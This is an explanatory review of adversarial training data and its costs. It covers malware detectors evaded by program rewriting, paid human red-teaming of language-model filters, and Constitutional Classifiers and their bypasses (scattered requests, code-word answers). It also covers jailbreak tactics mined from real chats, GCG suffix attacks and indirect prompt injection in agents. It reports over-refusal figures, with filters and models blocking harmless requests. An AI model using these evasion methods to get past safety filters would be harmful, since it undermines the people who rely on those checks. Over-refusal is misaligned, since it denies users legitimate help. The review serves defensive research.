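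Features can still help to rule out attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) shows that an attack with a real program is possible only if a matching attack on the features exists. But some attacks on the features have no matching program, so tests on features alone can make a detector look weaker than it is. The size of this error varies, and for one set of Android features, *PAD* (2023) reports that the side effects of modifying real programs did little to weaken the attacks.

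### Adversarial training on whole programs

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained detectors that read a program's bytes directly, which is impossible with EMBER's features. They used VTFeed, a set of 278,316 Windows programs from VirusTotal, about half of them malicious and the rest benign. They got it from the researchers who had collected it for an earlier study. The labels again came from antivirus products. A file counted as benign if no product flagged it and as malicious if at least 40 did.

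They used three kinds of alteration meant to preserve what a program does: rewriting instructions in an equivalent form, moving code within the file, and adding bytes that never run. The first two require software that can disassemble the program. Only 126,009 of the programs, or 45%, met this and the other requirements. The share was 62% for malicious programs and 28% for benign ones.

One pass through the training set needed 220,000 altered files. The original rewriting attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per file, so making them one after another would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues cut the average to 132 seconds by removing unnecessary computation and stopping the attack after five rounds instead of 200. They also ran more than 140 attacks at once on thirteen servers, so a pass took one to ten days. Carmon and colleagues had needed little more than a day for about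 ten million altered photographs.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded after one pass. The rows for rewriting and moving are averages over several training settings. The last column gives the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Alterations used in training | Rewriting succeeds | Moving succeeds | Adding succeeds | Unaltered malware caught |
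|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 90% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Rewriting | 10% | 81% | 83% | 95.4% |
| Moving | 15% | 14% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Adding | 16% | 66% | 30% | 90.1% |
| All three | 13% | 14% | 21% | 91.2% |
| Byte changes that break the program | 22% | 67% | 54% | 86% |

Training on one kind of alteration gave some protection against the others, but the amount varied greatly. Training on programs with moved code nearly halved the success of rewriting attacks, whereas training on rewritten programs hardly helped against added bytes. Lucas and colleagues also tested the detector trained on all three kinds against other alterations, such as renaming parts of the file. It recognised 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original detector. These results come from only 100 malicious files, although the researchers repeated the three main attacks five times on each.

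The false-alarm rate is the same in every row because Lucas and colleagues set each detector's threshold to produce it. The drawback of robustness therefore appears as missed malware, which rose from 3.9% to 8.8% with all three alterations. A company that wanted to keep catching 96% of malware would have to accept more false alarms, but they don't report how many. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Their test set had 13,926 benign files, so the threshold depended on about 14 of them. Harang and Rudd considered even EMBER's 100,000 benign test files too few to compare detectors reliably at such low rates. The shortage of benign software therefore makes robust detectors harder to test as well as to train.

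When Lucas and colleagues trained a detector on malware with moved code, they got most of the robustness from the first 40,000 altered files, which cut the attack's success from 90% to 21%. Using all 220,000 reduced it further to 14%, but the additional files mainly restored detection of unaltered malware, which rose from 89.8% to 94.8%. The alterations also had to target the current detector, since moving code at random lowered the attack's success only to 78%.

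The last row of the table is for a method that takes less computation because the altered files do not have to run. It gave moderate protection but missed more ordinary malware than any of the others. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), describes this method as faster but far less effective. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) similarly concludes from text, botnet and malware classifiers that unrealistic examples can protect against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions.

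### A detector that is retrained every month

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested adversarial training on a detector that has to keep up with new malware. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies it with an image network. Each month, they trained it on a fixed set of files from March to May 2024 plus 500 newly labelled files, then tested it on the following month's malware.

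The comparison used two attacks, PGD, which alters the picture, and MalGuise, which alters the program without changing what it does. The table gives averages over five months. The attack results count only malware that all the detectors caught before the attack. At the strictest false-alarm rate, this left as few as 54 files in one month.

| Alterations used in training | PGD succeeds (8/255) | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per month |
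|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training on altered pictures gave no reliable protection against altered programs. The difference between 12.9% and 10.2% is small compared with the variation from month to month, and some other versions of this training did worse than no defence. The 100% figure for PGD may also overstate the danger, because an altered picture may not correspond to a working program. This is strong evidence that altering features, though easier, can't always replace altering files.

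Using more data also made one detector worse. Altering the older malware as well as the new files took 24 times as long as altering only the new files, and the resulting detector missed more than two thirds of ordinary malware. Li and colleagues' explanation is that MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so the altered old files resembled neither ordinary malware nor the new month's files.

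### Why the data has to be replaced

Malware data goes out of date faster than image data because attackers write new programs and try to evade detectors that have learned the old ones. In Li and colleagues' data, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families (groups of related programs) had not appeared in the month before.

Even so, a detector can stay accurate for weeks. Joyce and colleagues' classifier still had an AUC of 0.997 on files that appeared up to 12 weeks after its training data ended. New families can be numerous but small. In the EMBER2024 test set, the 75 new families with at least ten files apiece made up less than 1% of the malware, while twelve large families accounted for about a third of the malware in the training and test sets. The classifier did noticeably worse on the new families, which may include the attacks that a company most needs to catch.

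Collection therefore has to be repeated. Li and colleagues' detector needs 500 new labels every month, or 6,000 a year, because with fewer it rejected nearly everything at low false-alarm rates. Each label requires either an expert's examination of the program or a slow test in an isolated environment. The altered copies must also be remade because they target the current detector, but for the new files this takes only about half an hour a month on 30 parallel processes.

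Public datasets age in the same way. Joyce and colleagues expect EMBER2024 to become outdated, so they published their collection code to let others repeat the collection with their own access to VirusTotal. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) still uses EMBER files that VirusTotal scanned before 2018, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a classifier trained on EMBER2018. Results on such old data may not hold for current malware.

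Benign software also changes with every update and new product. Li and colleagues had no collection dates for their 16,000 benign files, which came from Windows installations and common applications, so they assumed that benign software stayed the same. Their monthly costs therefore leave out replacing the benign files, which a company would have to collect itself or license.

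## Language-model attacks written by paid people

Text has no perturbation budget like the one for images, so an altered text can't be assumed to keep the original's label. Changing one word in "the knife missed him" to make it "the knife nicked him" changes whether anybody got hurt, while a complete rewrite might not. Between 2019 and 2022, three research groups dealt with this by paying people to find texts that made a model fail and to check one another's work.

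### Redwood Research's injury filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether adversarial training could make a model almost perfectly reliable in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They built a filter for a program that reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. The filter had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. Revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed also counted. They chose this task because people without special training could recognise the failures.

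The filter was a language model with 304 million weights that gave each continuation a score for how likely it was to contain an injury. After training it on ordinary stories, Ziegler and colleagues attacked it in three ways:

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets (a prompt and its continuation) on a web page that showed the filter's score, and could submit a snippet once the score fell below 5%.
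2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the filter accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, listing first those that would lower the score most.

One recorded attack with the tool began with text about a character who expects to search through more than a hundred bodies, and the filter scored this text at 67%. Within 23 minutes the attacker had lowered the score to 0.2%, mostly by replacing ordinary words with unusual ones, such as calling the building a "maze".

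More than 100 people labelled the snippets, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. The table shows the training data.

| Source | Snippets | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with generated continuations | 166,210 | 10% |
| Attacks written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Attacks written with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

A snippet without an injury is not a successful attack, because the filter was right to accept it. Only about 6,350 of the 18,910 attempts therefore succeeded. Paraphrasing had the lowest success rate, partly because many of the handwritten originals contained no injury either. Keeping only the paraphrases that the filter accepted also favoured harmless ones. A person had to label every snippet before it could be used for training.

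When Ziegler and colleagues added attacks to the training set, they removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so any improvement came from the kind of data, not the amount.

### Twice as long to find a failure

For the final tests, Ziegler and colleagues made the filter reject anything that scored above about 0.2%. This removed about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers liked the remaining ones almost as much as unfiltered ones. Contractors then attacked versions of the filter from before and after adversarial training. The table shows the average time per successful attack, excluding time spent checking labels, with 95% confidence intervals.

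| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The remaining failures were also somewhat milder. In the worst of ten sampled failures of the original filter, a character who claims to be fine is told to look at his hand, and the continuation is "It's your only one!" In the worst failure of the final filter, a woman who has already died sees her father smiling at her, which only implies that he is dead too.

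These times depend heavily on who is attacking. The contractors mostly found ambiguous cases, but one of the researchers used the same tool for about an hour and found a continuation in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The twenty-six minutes the contractors needed to find a failure is therefore weak evidence of how long a determined attacker would need to find a serious one.

Adversarial training did not measurably improve the filter on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the filter missed two before training and two after. With so few failures, the test could not have detected a moderate improvement. Redwood's researchers later concluded that they had fallen well short of their aim. They suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style, and that it was too small to learn much from about 6,000 attacks.

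### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Redwood updated its filter only a few times. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues had already collected a larger dataset in three rounds, each against a stronger model. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, received a passage and one of the three answers. They had to write a sentence for which that answer was correct but the model's answer was wrong. For a news report about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost, one worker wrote that the lamppost was stationary. This follows from the passage because lampposts don't move, but the model classified it as neither following from the passage nor contradicting it. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and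 had up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people checked every apparent success, and a third settled disagreements.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, trained on rounds 1 and 2 |
| Examples collected | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
| Apparent model errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
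| Average attempts | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

Nie and colleagues' figures show that the time fell in the third round, although they write that it went up with later rounds. The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the average number of attempts rose again, to 7.4, while the time fell slightly, to 337 seconds. The model had become harder to fool, but the workers were spending less time on each attempt.

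Checking mattered more as the models improved. In the first round, 62% of the apparent errors were genuine, compared with 49% in the later rounds. When a model is wrong less often, a larger share of its apparent errors are mistakes by the writer. Unchecked examples were much less useful for training, and those from the later rounds barely improved the model.

To measure the value of the data, Nie and colleagues replaced part of an ordinary training set with the same number of adversarial examples. On adversarial test examples, where guessing would give 33%, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45% to 73% for the first round, from 26% to 43% for the second, and from 27% to 42% for the third. Its accuracy on an ordinary test stayed at about 92%.

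But a model given only the workers' sentences, without the passages, scored 46% on the second round and 43% on the third. The best RoBERTa model, given both, scored 49% and 44%. Most of the improvement in those rounds could therefore come from habits in the workers' wording. Nie and colleagues argue that the tests were simply very hard, since training on their data alone also gave good results on an ordinary test.

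Sorting errors by type can help researchers decide which examples to buy next. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, hand-labelled the development examples from all three rounds by the kind of reasoning they require. Nie and colleagues' own smaller analysis found that over 30% of examples in the first two rounds relied on numbers or dates, but fewer than a fifth did in the third.

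### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is harder than judging whether somebody gets hurt in a story. The AI company Anthropic had to make the harder judgment when it paid people to red-team its models, which means attacking them to find their failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 conversations in which 324 workers in the United States tried to make a model say something harmful.

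After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues used these choices to train another model to score replies for harmlessness. Even a failed attack therefore produced a comparison to train on, whereas in Redwood's project it supplied only another harmless example.

They used the scoring model to pick the least harmful of 16 generated replies, which made the chatbot hardest to attack, though often because its answers were evasive. They also used it to train the chatbot to write replies with high scores. Larger chatbots trained this way were harder to attack as measured by the scoring model, but that measure is biased in their favour because they were trained to score well on it. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size.

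The collection is less varied than its size suggests. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and some used templates, such as asking for a word that starts with a given letter and insults a group. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, so repeating a template was a quick way to earn more. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. The workers also never asked a chatbot to play a malevolent character, an approach that Anthropic's own staff found would make it produce offensive text.

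Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations to see whether people agreed on which attacks had succeeded. Agreement was low. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32 on a five-point scale when the attacker's own rating was included. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when the attackers' ratings were also left out. The corresponding figure for the Adversarial NLI test and development sets was about 0.7, but those sets contain only examples that had passed a check.

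Some conversations also required knowledge that the workers may not have had. A person with no training in chemistry can't tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making a drug would work. Even on Redwood's simpler task, labellers disagreed on 10% of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Attacks tend to be cases where the definition is unclear, so their labels cost more to check and are still less reliable.

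### The cost of one usable example

A usable example here is an attack that made the model fail and passed a check by other people. Its cost in wages is

cost = wage × (writing time + number of checks × time per check)

Nie and colleagues raised their writers' pay as the rounds became harder and added a bonus for confirmed errors, but they don't give the amounts. Redwood hired its labellers through another company and did not know their hourly pay. The calculation below therefore uses $20 an hour, the least Anthropic paid its reviewers in 2022, and assumes each check takes one minute.

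In Redwood's final test, two people checked each attack, and a third settled about a tenth of the cases. The attacks passed 84% of the time, so each usable example took about 2.5 checks.

The 199 seconds published for Adversarial NLI apparently leaves out many failed attempts. Only 18.3% of the sentences in the first round were confirmed errors, so workers wrote about 5.5 sentences per confirmed error, which took 5.3 minutes at 59 seconds per sentence. The table uses the same method for the later rounds but includes only the Wikipedia passages from the third round.

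| Model attacked | Writing time | Checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 5.3 minutes | 3.2 | $2.83 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 11.5 minutes | 4.1 | $5.20 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 11.0 minutes | 4.3 | $5.10 |
| Injury filter before training, with tool | 13 minutes | 2.5 | $5.17 |
| Injury filter after training, with tool | 26 minutes | 2.5 | $9.50 |
| Injury filter before training, without tool | 20 minutes | 2.5 | $7.50 |
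| Injury filter after training, without tool | 44 minutes | 2.5 | $15.50 |

In both projects, the cost of an example roughly doubled once the model had improved. If an attempt takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p, each success takes t/p minutes on average, so halving the success rate doubles the writing time. The rarest failures therefore cost the most to find. Redwood's tool saved $2.33 per example when writers attacked the original filter and $6.00 when they attacked the improved one.

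Anthropic's figures give a similar result. Ganguli and colleagues put the workers' pay at $60,000 or more, which is at least $1.54 per conversation. The workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful, so each success cost about $4.40 in wages, though most of these judgments were not independently checked. Including engineers' time and computing would make the total at least ten times as high, so wages were only a small part of the cost.

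Carmon and colleagues took half a million extra photographs from an existing collection. Half a million usable attacks at $9.50 each would cost $4.75 million in wages, even if the filter didn't improve. If the writing time doubled in each of four further rounds, one example would take about seven hours and cost $140. The four doublings are only an illustration, because Redwood measured just one, and the cost of Adversarial NLI examples hardly changed in the third round.

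### The strain of reading harmful text

Attack writers and reviewers spend hours with text about violence, abuse and self-harm. Ganguli and colleagues asked specialists in content moderation how to protect them, and followed much of their advice. Writers could choose their own topics and avoid any that upset them. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview each conversation and skip it. Anthropic paid reviewers by the hour, because strict quotas can add to the stress, and gave them a chat channel for talking to each other and the researchers.

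Ganguli and colleagues also asked the reviewers how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive". Several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work.

This is weak evidence that the work is harmless. The averages come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work distressing could have stopped reviewing or ignored the survey. The researchers wanted to track the reviewers' wellbeing over time, but the responses were too irregular. The survey also covered only reviewers, not the 307 Mechanical Turk workers among the attackers, who were paid by the task and were not in the chat channel.

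### What people can add

People are slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to let models write the attacks. Ziegler and colleagues tried this by rewarding a language model for snippets on which two versions of the filter disagreed. The snippets varied too little, and the two versions often disagreed because one had wrongly rejected a harmless snippet.

They also gave a general reason to expect difficulty. If a language model could reliably recognise injuries that the filter missed, developers could use that model as the filter. A person can supply knowledge that neither model has.

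This argument is weaker when the filter has to be small and fast, because a larger model can then be more capable than the filter. Writing an attack can also be easier than detecting one, since the writer starts with an injury and only has to disguise it. Redwood's failed attempt was in 2022, and language models have improved greatly since, so it is poor evidence of what they can write now.

People may still be most useful for inventing new kinds of attack. For example, Anthropic's staff found role-playing attacks that had not appeared in almost 39,000 conversations by paid workers. This also suggests that who writes the attacks matters more than how many people write them.

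Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, later had ten full-time red-teamers write the 1,000 prompts for *Adversarial Robustness*, a test it retired in January 2025. It selected them through three rounds of interviews. Their backgrounds ranged from chemistry to creative writing, and their methods included fictional stories, slang and appeals to authority. They wrote over 90% of the prompts without targeting a particular model, so the test doesn't show how long a red-teamer needs to defeat one.

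Developers can also combine the two sources by paying people to find a new approach and using a model to produce variations on it. Redwood, for example, turned fewer than 2,000 handwritten attacks into more than 14,000 paraphrases for training and validation. This reduced the writing, but people still had to label the paraphrases, most of which contained no injury.

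## Language-model attacks written by models or taken from users

Even Redwood's generated paraphrases needed human labels. Developers can avoid most of this labelling by asking a model to write a specific kind of text, because the request determines the label. Anthropic trained filters for its chatbot Claude this way. Other researchers took attack methods from the records of real users, or generated a thousand attacks from a single observed one.

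### Filters trained from written rules

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a question it should refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field such as chemical weapons. They began with a constitution, a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content in plain English. "Purifying restricted chemicals" is on the forbidden side, for example, and "explaining high-school chemistry" on the permitted side. They then made the training data in four steps:

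1. A model without the usual training to refuse writes questions for every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals.
3. Further programs translate the texts, paraphrase them and disguise them with known jailbreak methods.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless conversations, which they bought from contractors.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on these texts as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier scores the answer again after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop a harmful answer before it is complete.

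They tested a first version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one, though the estimate could be off by more than a thousand hours in either direction. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

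The second version used a smaller model, more training data and a new constitution limited to chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks instead of a second bounty. The guarded chatbot blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and running the chatbot took 23.7% more compute.

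The test attacks used disguises that were absent from the training data, so the 95% result is good evidence of transfer to unfamiliar attacks. The figure is probably inflated, though, because Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset. They also suspect that many of the unfamiliar disguises damaged the chatbot's answers, making them look odd and easier to catch.

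More training data and more kinds of disguise both made the filters more robust. The published results give the amount of data only on a relative scale, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many texts a filter like this needs.

### Why harmless look-alikes matter as much as attacks

A filter could stop every attack by blocking every request, so developers first decide how many harmless requests it may block, and then set the lowest threshold that stays within that limit.

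Suppose a filter may block at most five in every thousand harmless requests. If its training data included no school chemistry, it might give a score of 0.8 to twenty school chemistry questions in every thousand requests. The threshold then has to be above 0.8, and an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on school chemistry lowers the scores of those questions to 0.1, the threshold can fall to 0.5, and the filter blocks the same attack, which still scores 0.7.

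Sharma and colleagues found that including the texts generated from the permitted categories improved robustness by over 40% compared with leaving them out. Both versions had also trained on the contractors' ordinary conversations, so ordinary harmless text could not replace harmless text close to the boundary.

The permitted list had three parts: harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as writing a phishing message. The last part was included because the filters were meant to block only harmful chemistry, and the chatbot's own training was supposed to deal with phishing. Removing any of the three parts made the filters worse.

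The filters still had trouble with some harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is written for specialists. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the cause may be the filters' limited knowledge of chemistry as much as their training data.

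For the second version, Sharma and colleagues dropped the attacks and harmless examples from an automated red-teaming system, because the supposedly harmless ones were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier. They also warn that weak attacks can make a filter worse, and recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model. Generating texts from rules therefore reduces labelling, but the texts still need quality control.

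### A filter at a fraction of the cost

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first found ways to defeat the earlier design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text, or get the chatbot to answer in code words, which an output classifier cannot interpret from the answer alone.

The remedy needed no new kind of training data. Cunningham and colleagues gave the existing type of input classifier the question and the answer together. This took more computation, so they added a small filter that passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. Finally, they replaced the small filter with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded chatbot already computes while it writes.

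The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing, relative to the first row | Attack queries | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
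| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because the counts are so small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four serious attacks. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and much effort.

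Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The fairer comparison is with their own version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The two designs in between had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

The probe also shows how developers can get by with coarse labels. Each label covers a whole exchange, yet a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and a filter that scores every token shouldn't learn to condemn the opening. The training loss therefore gives the token at position t the weight

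wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's current score for harm, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is set to 1. If the scores at three points are −4, 0 and 3, the weights are 0.1%, 4.7% and 95.2%. Almost all of the loss comes from the point that already looks most harmful, so the probe can call the opening harmless without penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the loss on the worst false alarm. Nobody has to mark where the harm begins.

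The probe learned from about a quarter of the generated exchanges. More examples did not improve it, whereas the 2025 filters kept improving with more data. The probe probably stopped improving sooner because it has far fewer adjustable weights than a language model.

### Tactics taken from real chats

Models asked to invent attacks tend to repeat themselves. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for more varied attacks in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, where some users had attempted attacks without being asked to.

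Jiang and colleagues kept about 16,850 prompts that a moderation tool had flagged and that got a harmful answer from a lightly trained chatbot. They read around 200 and wrote down 35 tactics, such as presenting a request as humour or adding a content warning. They then used GPT-4 to search the rest for these tactics and new ones, which found 105,438 instances. Merging near-duplicates left 5,688 distinct tactics.

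The users' prompts combined an average of 6.3 tactics each, compared with 1.8 in a sample of 500 prompts from the red-teaming data that Ganguli and colleagues had paid for. The comparison favours the users, because Jiang and colleagues had already discarded the prompts that failed. Still, the gap is consistent with some of the paid workers having reused simple templates.

To make training data, a model rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and two filters removed results that had wandered off the subject or become harmless. The finished dataset, WildJailbreak, pairs each prompt with a suitable reply and has four parts:

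| | Harmful, paired with a refusal | Harmless, paired with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Request disguised with tactics | 82,728 | 78,706 |

The harmless direct requests resemble harmful ones on the surface. One asks how to eliminate bacteria when preparing raw sushi, for instance.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a language model with 7 billion weights on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full mixture included 50,000 examples from each part. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded and how often the model refused disguised but harmless ones. "Outside jailbreaks" are from DAN, a separate collection of jailbreak prompts that people wrote and shared.

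| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests succeed | WildJailbreak attacks succeed | Outside jailbreaks succeed | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
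| Disguised harmful requests only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, because it had learned to react to how a request looked rather than to what the user wanted.

Harmless examples also helped against real attacks. With training on disguised harmful requests alone, outside jailbreaks succeeded 44.3% of the time. Adding direct harmful requests lowered this to 36.7%, and adding disguised harmless ones lowered it to 16.0%. This is probably because a model that can't rely on the prompt's style has to learn to recognise the request inside it, which carries over to other styles.

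The model resisted nearly all attacks built from WildJailbreak's tactics, but one in seven jailbreaks from other sources still succeeded. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that model-written prompts do not fully resemble those that people write.

Training on 2,000 examples already made a clear difference. Reaching 95% on a combined measure of resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones took up to 60,000 examples, mixed with 150,000 general ones. At the wages paid to the human attack writers, 60,000 attacks would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The model's general abilities hardly changed, falling slightly on one test and rising on another.

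### One observed attack and a thousand variations

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak in use may have only one example of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection one example can provide in *Rapid Response*. They gave the defender one successful attack from each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy, keeping the style of the attack but changing the harmful request. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an input filter from Meta, on these variations and harmless prompts from WildChat.

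Fine-tuning cut the success of new attacks using the same six strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success of attacks using altered versions of those strategies, such as a different cipher, by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the observed examples, and 1.3% with all the variations. Peng and colleagues repeated the observed examples until both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. Using a much more capable model to write the variations helped less, with the strongest model lowering the success rate by about 40% relative to the weakest.

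Another defence used text-matching patterns that a model wrote from the same examples. It did almost as well as the fine-tuned filter on the original strategies but much worse on the altered ones, so the filter evidently learned something more general than the examples' wording.

One example per strategy is therefore enough only when supplemented with thousands of generated examples, and only against attacks similar to one that somebody has already noticed. Peng and colleagues did not test strategies unlike all six. They point out that the approach suits harms that take many exchanges, where a developer has time to react, but not harms that a single answer can cause.

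### Whether larger models need fewer examples

Redwood's researchers thought their filter had improved only a little partly because it was small. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of size directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using text classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights on tasks such as spotting spam.

Howe and colleagues used a method close to adversarial training for images. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens that make the classifier fail when appended to the original text. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered texts. Because a short string of nonsense rarely changes whether a message is spam, each attacked text could keep its label, and nobody had to write or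 check it individually.

On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, or about 1,000 attacked texts. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computing overall, because each round required more. Part of their advantage existed before training. Where larger models started out more robust, they stayed ahead, but training did not widen the gap.

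Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, a classifier with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

How well the training transferred depended on how the new attack differed:

- Against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds tokens at the end, models of every size kept their robustness.
- When the attacker inserted the tokens nine tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of it and small ones much less.
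- When the attacker put the tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

The last result suggests that training on a narrow set of attacks may not protect a model against even slight variations. Models trained on attacks at the end of a text lost their protection when the same kind of attack came at the start, regardless of model size. Training on random tokens also gave large models little protection against GCG, much as training image models on random noise is a poor substitute for training them on real attacks.

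Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing attackers and defenders need. At any given model size, if the defender doubled their computing, the attacker could offset it by less than doubling their own. This advantage shrank as models grew but remained in every model they tested. It might disappear in larger ones.

### Instructions planted in documents

An agent is a language model that acts for a user, for example by reading email or web pages and then using other programs. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can plant an instruction there, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A filter that looks for harmful requests may find nothing, because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful and the planted instruction may be an ordinary one that is wrong only because it came from someone other than the user.

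*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a way to make training data for this problem without human attackers. It uses an existing dataset in which each entry has an instruction and, where needed, a text to apply it to:

1. Take one entry, such as a request to summarise a review together with the review itself.
2. Take the instruction from another entry and plant it at a random position in the review.
3. Record the original model's answer to the first request without the planted instruction. This is the preferred answer.
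4. Record its answer to the planted instruction alone. This is the rejected answer.
5. Train the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely when it sees the altered review.

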